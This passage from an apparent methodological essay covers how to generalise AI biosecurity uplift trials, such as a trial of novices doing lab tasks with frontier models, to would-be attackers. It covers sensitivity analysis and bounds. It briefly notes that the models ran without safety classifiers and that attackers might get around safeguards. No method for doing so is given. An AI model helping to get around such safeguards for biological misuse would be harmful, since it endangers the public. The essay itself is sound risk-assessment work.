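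Egami and Hartman also require that the treatment not affect the context moderators. This assumption could easily fail for attackers, because AI might help them raise money or plan purchases. AI access would then affect their equipment, as it affected working hours in the earlier example, and the formula would need separate weights with and without AI.

### The Active Site conditions one by one

Volunteers had free use of a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them to use the machines, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. An attacker who lacks something essential gains nothing from better advice, so the trial would overstate the effect. For an attacker with inferior equipment, the effect could be larger or smaller than in the trial. AI could be more useful because there are more problems to solve than in a laboratory where the right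 tool is available. But if the model's advice is meant for standard equipment, following it could waste the attacker's time and materials.

Volunteers could not ask anyone for help, because Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice without external assistance. AI may add less for an attacker who has an experienced friend, because the friend already answers many of the same questions. But a friend who knew the field might have spotted the wrong DNA fragments in the models' suggestions, and then AI and the friend together would add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

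Volunteers could not study at home, so they had at most 156 hours for the tasks, whereas attackers may have no deadline. If AI mainly speeds people up, a deadline exaggerates its effect on who eventually succeeds, because slower people would have succeeded later. That may be true of cell culture, where most of the internet arm succeeded anyway. On the harder tasks, a deadline could hide an effect. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI arm. They argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the conditions as intentionally very challenging. With more time, some of the people who made partial progress might have finished, unless the remaining steps depended on manual skills that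 AI could not teach.

The volunteers received four hours of training in AI use, including exercises on writing prompts, uploading images and catching false answers. An attacker without this training might gain less from AI than the volunteers did, and one with a year of daily practice might gain more. The training seems to have left plenty of room for improvement, since 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though a model can hardly diagnose a failing cell culture from a novice's description alone. It is unclear whether images would have helped, because people who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

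The trial ran the models without safety classifiers, which is appropriate for testing what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Attackers who use the public version may get refusals, and the trial overstates the effect for them. Attackers who get around the safeguards or download a model without any are closer to the trial's conditions, though they may lose time or have to use a weaker model.

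A trial that left the safeguards on would have a different problem, because safeguards change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of many models on 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of benign prompts answered by one Anthropic model rose from about 37% to 57%. Two volunteers who used that model a few weeks apart would have received different treatments, even though the model's name was the same.

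### Steps that the trial left out

Unlike the volunteers, an attacker has to obtain materials and set up a laboratory before starting any of the trial's tasks. The effect of AI on the whole project also depends on whether it helps with these steps.

Suppose AI raises success at the task from 5% to 8%, and only 10% of attackers get through a prior step without AI. The table assumes that those who get through succeed at the task at the trial's rates.

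| | Without AI | With AI | Gain, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone, as in the trial | 5% | 8% | 3 | 1.6 |
| AI does not affect the prior step | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | 10% × 8% = 0.8% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| AI doubles success at the prior step | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | 20% × 8% = 1.6% | 1.1 | 3.2 |

As with the steps after a proxy task, a prior step that AI does not affect reduces the gain in percentage points but leaves the ratio of success rates unchanged. If AI also doubles the success rate at the prior step, the trial's ratio is too low, while its gain in points is still too high. AI would have to raise success at the prior step from 10% to about 44% for the gain over both steps to reach the trial's 3 points.

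The last row probably overstates AI's effect. People who get through the prior step only because of AI may be less capable than those who would have managed without it. If these less capable people succeed at the task 4% of the time instead of 8%, overall success with AI is $10\% \times 8\% + 10\% \times 4\% = 1.2\%$, and the ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.4.

Forecasters also expect the effect on real events to be smaller than the effect in a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood would double if, for example, a quarter of the existing risk grew fivefold and the rest did not change, since $0.25 \times 5 + 0.75 = 2$. A prior step that the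 uplift does not affect cannot explain the gap by itself, because it would leave the ratio at five. The forecasters may have thought that many potential attackers are not novices, or doubted that a trial result would hold outside the laboratory. Their forecasts are judgements about a hypothetical result, so they are weak evidence about which explanation is right.

### Secrecy

Unlike trial volunteers, attackers have to hide what they are doing, which could make AI more valuable to them by cutting them off from people who would otherwise help. Suppose someone who can consult an experienced colleague succeeds 12% of the time without AI and 13% with it, while someone working alone succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 8% with it. Losing the colleague makes the attacker less likely to succeed with or without AI, but it raises the effect of AI from one percentage point to three. On this account,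 Active Site's volunteers, who were barred from getting outside help, resembled secretive attackers more closely than ordinary students would.

Secrecy can also reduce how much AI helps attackers. A commercial provider may keep records of conversations, so a cautious attacker might leave out details that a volunteer would type in. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. An attacker's vagueness would therefore have made AI less helpful in 2025 and may matter less now, so the bias from ignoring secrecy can change with the model.

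In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of state and terrorist programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert organisations often fail because secrecy keeps their members apart and stops know-how from spreading. AI might give a small, isolated team expertise that the team could not safely seek from others, but it could do much less about leaders who withhold information or members who do not trust one another. Where those problems are the bottleneck, better technical advice would go unused. These programmes predate modern AI, so their history helps identify constraints that a trial should reproduce, but it does not show how AI changes them.

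Active Site's volunteers all worked alone, so their results cannot show whether AI helps an isolated team more than a well-connected one. Researchers could find out by giving teams a harmless project and randomising both AI access and how freely the members may communicate. According to the METR essay, studies of expert teams are likely to be substantially harder to run than studies of novices, partly because such teams are harder to recruit.

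## Drawing conclusions when an effect modifier is unmeasured

Uplift trials rarely record traits such as persistence and risk tolerance, so an assessor who transports a result usually knows that the measured covariates $X$ leave out something relevant. The resulting error depends on how strongly the missing trait changes the effect of AI and how much more common the trait is among attackers than among trial participants. The assessor can't estimate either quantity from the trial data, but may be able to bound one or both.

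### The size of the error

Suppose volunteers and attackers would gain equally from AI, on average, if they had the same $X$ and the same value of a yes-or-no characteristic $U$, but the trial recorded only $X$. Among people with $X=x$, let $\delta_1(x)$ be the average gain from AI for those with $U=1$ and $\delta_0(x)$ the average gain for those with $U=0$. Let $s_V(x)$ be the share of volunteers with $U=1$ and $s_A(x)$ the share of attackers. Each population's average gain is a mixture of the two:

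$$\begin{aligned}
\text{volunteers: } & \delta_0(x) + s_V(x)\,[\delta_1(x)-\delta_0(x)], \\
\text{attackers: } & \delta_0(x) + s_A(x)\,[\delta_1(x)-\delta_0(x)].
\end{aligned}$$

Transport uses the first line in place of the second. Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{true effect} - \text{transported effect} = [\delta_1(x)-\delta_0(x)] \times [s_A(x)-s_V(x)].$$

Averaging this over the attackers' distribution of $X$ gives the error in the overall estimate.

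In the earlier example, reweighting by training gave an effect of 10.2 points among attackers. Suppose that persistence adds 10 points to the effect of AI, and that 30% of volunteers and 80% of attackers are persistent at each level of training. The last column uses the attackers' mix of 40% untrained and 60% trained.

| Gain from AI, in points | Untrained | Trained | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
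| People who are not persistent | 0 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Persistent people | 10 | 22 | 17.2 |
| Volunteers (30% persistent) | 3 | 15 | 10.2 |
| Attackers (80% persistent) | 8 | 20 | 15.2 |

The error is $10 \times (0.8-0.3) = 5$ points, so the true effect is 15.2. The error would be zero if persistent people gained no more than others with the same training, or if 30% of attackers were persistent, as among the volunteers. A difference in persistence causes error only if it remains after adjusting for $X$. If attackers were more persistent than volunteers only because more of them were trained, the share of persistent people would be the same in both groups at each level of training, and the transported effect would be correct.

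Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, prove a version for traits measured on a numerical scale, assuming that the effect of AI changes linearly with the trait. The average level of the trait then replaces the share with $U=1$.

Several traits may be missing at once. If they change the effect independently, the errors from omitting them add up. Suppose skill at judging AI output adds 15 points to the effect and is 20 percentage points less common among attackers. Omitting it contributes an error of −3 points, which offsets part of the 5-point error from persistence. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues, 2016) treats $U$ as a composite of everything that still modifies the effect after adjustment. This covers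 all the missing traits, but it is hard to form a well-founded opinion about a composite.

### Limiting the two factors

An assessor who does not know the values of the two factors may still be willing to set upper limits on them. If persistence changes the effect by at most 15 points, and its prevalence differs between volunteers and attackers by at most 60 percentage points, the error is at most $15 \times 0.6 = 9$ points in either direction. The effect among attackers then lies between 1.2 and 19.2 points.

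That range does not account for chance, so Asiaee and colleagues extend both ends of the confidence interval by the margin. With 76 people in each arm, the 95% interval around 10.2 would run from about −9 to 29, and extending it would give about −18 to 38. The assumed limits also have to be right. In their simulations, ranges based on the correct limit for the modifier's strength always contained the true effect, but ranges based on too small a limit never did.

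The same calculation can be run backwards to find how strongly a missing trait would have to act to overturn a conclusion. To reduce 10.2 points to zero, the product of the two factors would have to be −10.2. Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing this threshold with the influence of traits the trial did measure. Adjusting for training moved the estimate by 4.8 points, from 5.4 to 10.2, so a missing trait would have to matter more than twice as much as training. This is reassuring only if training is among the strongest modifiers. Researchers record training because it is easy to record, and persistence could well matter more.

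### Bias functions

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, offer a method that does not require naming the missing traits. The assessor states directly how much attackers' average outcomes differ from those of volunteers with the same $X$:

$$b_a(x) = E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=0] - E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=1].$$

(Dahabreh and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.) Adding these corrections to the trial's results gives

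$$E[Y^1-Y^0 \mid R=0] = \sum_x [\Delta(x) + b_1(x) - b_0(x)]\,P(X=x \mid R=0).$$

The effect depends only on the gap $b_1(x)-b_0(x)$. A gap of zero is the difference version of exchangeability. In the persistence example, the gap is 5 points at each level of training. The assessor repeats the calculation over a range of gaps and reports how the answer changes.

Dahabreh and colleagues tried this on a hepatitis C trial, using one research centre's results to predict the treatment effect on platelet counts at another. To choose a plausible range of gaps between centres, they compared all ten in the trial. Average counts differed between centres by up to about 40 units among treated patients and 56 among untreated, so they tried gaps of up to 60 units in either direction. The estimated effect changed sign only when the gap exceeded 25 to 30 units in one direction. No uplift trial has run at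 ten centres, so assessors have much less basis for choosing a range.

The method is awkward when success is rare. Suppose 1% of volunteers succeed without AI and 2% with it. Subtracting 3 percentage points from either arm would give attackers a negative success rate, while adding as many as 98 would still give a possible one. Dahabreh and colleagues consider bias functions best suited to outcomes with no upper or lower limit. If the assessor allows each arm to differ by one point either way, the effect among attackers lies between −1 and 3 points, but this range is narrow mostly because the assessor chose one point.

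*Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (2025) describes a narrower analysis for cases where patients may stick to a treatment better inside a trial than outside it because of payments or frequent visits. The analyst specifies the relative difference in adherence and recalculates the outcome. An assessor could do the same for how consistently attackers would use AI compared with paid volunteers, if the trial logged its participants' AI use.

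### Multiplying the odds

A later method handles success-or-failure outcomes better. In Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, the analyst specifies one number per arm that tilts the volunteers' distribution of outcomes towards higher or lower values. When the outcome is success or failure, this amounts to multiplying the volunteers' odds of success by a factor $\theta_a$. If $p_a(x)$ is the success rate of volunteers with $X=x$ in arm $a$, the success rate of similar attackers is

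$$P(Y^a=1 \mid X=x, R=0) = \frac{\theta_a\,p_a(x)}{\theta_a\,p_a(x) + 1 - p_a(x)}.$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. When $\theta_0=\theta_1=1$, the formula gives the ordinary transported estimate. For the training example, it gives these effects among attackers, in points.

| Attackers' odds without AI, relative to similar volunteers | Half the odds with AI | Same odds with AI | Double the odds with AI |
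|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.7 | 16.5 | 29.3 |
| Same | 0.4 | 10.2 | 23.0 |
| Double | −9.4 | 0.4 | 13.2 |

The estimate is fairly stable, ranging from 6.7 to 13.2 points, if attackers have the same advantage or disadvantage in both arms. It changes much more if the advantage exists in only one arm. A trait that helps people succeed without AI will often help them with it too, so an assessor might reasonably give less weight to the corner cells where the odds move in opposite directions. The trial cannot support or contradict that judgement because, as Dahabreh and colleagues note, the model has no testable implications for the data.

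In the rare-success trial, AI raises success from 1% to 2%, and allowing the odds in each arm to halve or double gives effects from −1.0 to 3.4 points. But a well-trained team might have 20 times a volunteer's odds of success, and multiplying the odds in both arms by 20 gives success rates of 16.8% and 29.0%, an effect of 12.2 points. When nearly all volunteers fail, using a seemingly modest range of multipliers means assuming that nearly all attackers would fail too.

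### Worst-case bounds

Instead of guessing, an assessor could calculate the range of effects that remain possible. With no assumptions about attackers, AI could change their success rate by anywhere from −100 to 100 percentage points. Knowing that few attackers succeed without AI narrows this range, but mostly by ruling out large decreases, which matter less than increases. If 1% succeed without AI, then AI can lower the rate by at most one point but could still raise it by up to 99.

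Narrower bounds require some connection between attackers and volunteers. One possibility is to assume that people of the same kind, as described by $X$ and $U$ together, succeed equally often in both populations, and that no kind of person is more than $k$ times as common among attackers as among volunteers. The attackers' success rate in each arm can then be at most $k$ times the volunteers' rate. This follows because each kind of person contributes at most $k$ times as many successes to the attackers' average as to the volunteers'. The effect among attackers therefore lies between

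$$-k\,P(Y=1 \mid A=0, R=1) \quad \text{and} \quad k\,P(Y=1 \mid A=1, R=1),$$

with neither limit extending beyond 100 points.

These bounds are tighter when success is rare. If $k$ is 5 and the trial's success rates are 1% without AI and 2% with it, the effect lies between −5 and 10 points. If many volunteers had resembled capable attackers and AI had helped such people greatly, more of the AI arm would have succeeded. This argument is weaker when fewer volunteers resemble such attackers. With $k=50$, the upper limit is 100 points, because a group making up 2% of the AI arm could account for all of its successes.

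In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of participants without AI and 5.2% of those with it completed the core sequence. With $k=5$, these rates give a range from −33 to 26 percentage points for AI's effect on attackers' success, before allowing for chance. This would rule out AI turning typical attackers from near-certain failures into near-certain successes, but not a large effect. The range applies only to attackers working under the trial's conditions.

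### Claims about direction only

Sometimes an assessor can judge the sign of each factor but not its size. If persistence increases the effect of AI and is more common among attackers, the error is positive and the transported effect is a lower limit. The training example would then support a claim that AI adds at least 10.2 points for attackers, apart from sampling error. For this limit to hold, both signs must be correct at each level of $X$, or at least on average across levels, and no other missing trait may outweigh persistence in the opposite direction. The sign for persistence may also differ between an easy proxy task and a hard attack, as in the model of repeated attempts.

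How useful such a claim is depends on the trial's result. A lower limit may be enough to justify safeguards if the trial finds a large effect, but if it finds little or none, a lower limit does almost nothing to narrow down how large the effect might be. In the core sequence of the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the effect ran from roughly −9 to 6 points. An assessor who believes that the trial understates the effect among attackers can conclude only that the effect among them is probably above −9 points. One who believes that the trial overstates it could conclude that it is probably below 6 points, which would be much more reassuring.

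Whether we assume attackers gain more or less than volunteers matters more when success is rare. If AI raises volunteers' success rate from 1% to 2%, and attackers also succeed 1% of the time without AI, then attackers' gain could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percentage points if they gain at least as much as volunteers, but only from −1 to 1 if they gain at most as much. A null result from a volunteer trial is therefore reassuring about attackers only if we can defend the assumption that they gain no more than volunteers.

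### Measuring the trait in the trial, or measuring a proxy

Measuring persistence among volunteers before random assignment would remove one of the two unknowns, even if nobody could measure it among attackers. The trial could then estimate how much persistence changes the effect of AI, and only its prevalence among attackers would need guessing. In the training example, if a share $s$ of attackers are persistent at each level of training, the effect among attackers is

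$$10.2 + 10\,(s - 0.3) \text{ points}.$$

The uplift for attackers ranges from 7.2 points if none are persistent to 17.2 if all are. Given the assumed mix of training, an assessor who knew nothing about attackers' persistence could still conclude that AI helps them substantially. But the 10-point difference is hard to estimate, because with 76 people in each arm its standard error would be about 11 points.

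Nguyen and colleagues studied a real case of this kind, in which a trial of smoking treatment for people with drug or alcohol problems suggested that the treatment worked less well for those more addicted to cigarettes. The trial measured addiction on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.05, but the national survey describing the target population did not measure it. Nguyen and colleagues varied the target population's average from 3 to 5. The estimated effect ranged from 9.9 to 5.1 fewer cigarettes a day, so the conclusion that the treatment helps did not depend on the missing figure.

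If nobody can measure the trait itself, a proxy may recover part of the correction. *Causal effect on a target population* (2021) analyses a proxy that equals the missing trait plus random noise. Adjusting for the proxy leaves this fraction of the original error:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{\text{variance of the trait} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

A proxy that is half noise removes half the error, and a very noisy one removes almost none. This assumes that the trait varies equally within both populations, is unrelated to the measured characteristics and changes the effect linearly. It also assumes that the noise behaves the same way in both populations. That assumption fails when a proxy means something different for attackers, as a biology degree did in the earlier example.

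Proxies for yes-or-no traits can also leave most of the error in place. Suppose volunteers take the frustrating practical test suggested earlier, and 80% of persistent people and 20% of others pass. If persistent and other attackers would pass at these same rates, the overall pass rate would be 38% for volunteers and 68% for attackers. Reweighting by test result as well as training raises the estimate from 10.2 to 11.8 points, so a test that classifies four in five people correctly removes only about a third of the 5-point error. Even this partial correction requires knowing what share of attackers would pass.

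Imputing the missing trait is no substitute for measuring it. *Causal effect on a target population* proves that predicting the trait from the measured characteristics $X$ with a linear model, then adjusting for the prediction, leaves the same error as ignoring the trait, because the prediction adds no information beyond $X$.

### Partial tests

An assessor could make a limited check on transport using attackers known to have worked without AI. The assessor would use the trial's control arm to predict how often such attackers succeed, given their training, and compare the prediction with their actual success rate. *Causal effect on a target population* recommends using outcomes from the target population in this way to look for a missing modifier, even if they cover only one arm.

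A match between attackers' records and the predicted success rate without AI would not establish that AI helps attackers as much as it helps volunteers. In the training example, the predicted rate is 14%. If persistence makes no difference without AI but adds 10 points with it, attackers' recorded success rate without AI would be exactly 14%, but the transported effect would be 5 points too low. A mismatch would not establish that the transported effect is wrong, either. If persistence adds 10 points in both arms, attackers without AI would succeed more often than predicted, but the transported effect would be correct.

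The lung cancer screening study described earlier mispredicted deaths without the new scan by far more than chance could explain, so the mean version of exchangeability had clearly failed. But Robertson and colleagues also estimated the reduction in the death rate under two different sets of assumptions, and chance could explain the gap between those estimates. The mismatch in predicted deaths therefore cast serious doubt on one set of assumptions but didn't settle whether the estimated effect was wrong.

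Records of attackers are also few and selective. If 30 recorded attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the records are little help in checking a prediction of 1%. Investigators are also more likely to learn of successful attacks than failed ones. If they learn of 90% of successes but only 30% of failures, a true success rate of 14% would appear in the records as 33%. Older cases are the most likely to have involved no AI, but those attackers also had different equipment and online resources.

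Comparing trials with different kinds of volunteers avoids these problems, since researchers observe both arms in every trial, but it can mislead in another way. *Comparing randomized trials* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2026) shows that an effect transported from one trial can disagree with another trial's result even when all the usual conditions for transport hold. The trials may have different engagement effects, for instance because only one of them gives participants quick test results on their samples. Agreement is guaranteed only if such features have no effect on outcomes, have the same effect in both trials, or change outcomes equally in both arms. If students gain more from AI than military personnel in separate trials, the difference may come from the laboratories rather than the participants. Running both trials under one protocol would make the comparison much more informative.

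### Checks in other fields

Researchers in other fields have been able to compare transported predictions with later results. The largest such check concerns letters that encourage American households to save electricity by comparing their usage with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households to test whether the first ten sites could have predicted the results at the other 101.

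The first ten sites supplied data on about 508,000 households, but these data did not accurately predict the letters' effect at later sites. In the working-paper version, Allcott (2012) adjusted for household characteristics that changed the effect, such as electric heating and usage relative to neighbours. The adjusted predictions were still too high by 0.64 percentage points with a linear model and 0.40 with reweighting. These errors are large relative to the average saving across all 111 trials, which was 1.31% of electricity use. The predictions for individual sites were also uncorrelated with the actual results.

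The early sites differed from later ones in ways related to the size of the effect. Electricity companies in more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also tended to start with heavy users, who had more to save. Allcott also considered the control-arm test but found it uninformative here, because how well usage without the letters could be predicted depended largely on the weather, while the letters' effect varied for many other reasons.

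Other checks have given mixed results. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which psychologists repeated the same experiments at 65 sites. It predicted each site's result from another's after adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, education and political views. The 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals with no adjustment. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the disagreement between sites' results.

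Adjustment has also succeeded. According to Jin and colleagues, Kern and others found in 2016 that adjusted predictions in another multi-site dataset were unbiased on average. But errors at individual sites can cancel out in an average, so a prediction could still be wrong for an assessor's single target population. In the hepatitis C example, the second centre's raw result differed considerably from the prediction, but most of the disagreement disappeared after Dahabreh and colleagues corrected for chance differences between that centre's treated and untreated patients. Part of the disagreement therefore came from error in the benchmark, which was based on only 92 patients.

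Jin and colleagues suggest a way to use measured differences even when adjusting for them is not enough. After standardising both, they found that the unexplained shift between two sites was usually no larger than the shift in measured characteristics. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals. The worst-case intervals were reliable only when the researchers used the actual results to set their width. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to sites that were trying to run the same study and differed through many small accidents. They give a change in recruitment, from university students to middle-aged people, as a case where it may not hold. Attackers differ from volunteers far more systematically than that, so an assessor who assumes that the unmeasured difference is about as large as the measured one may underestimate it.
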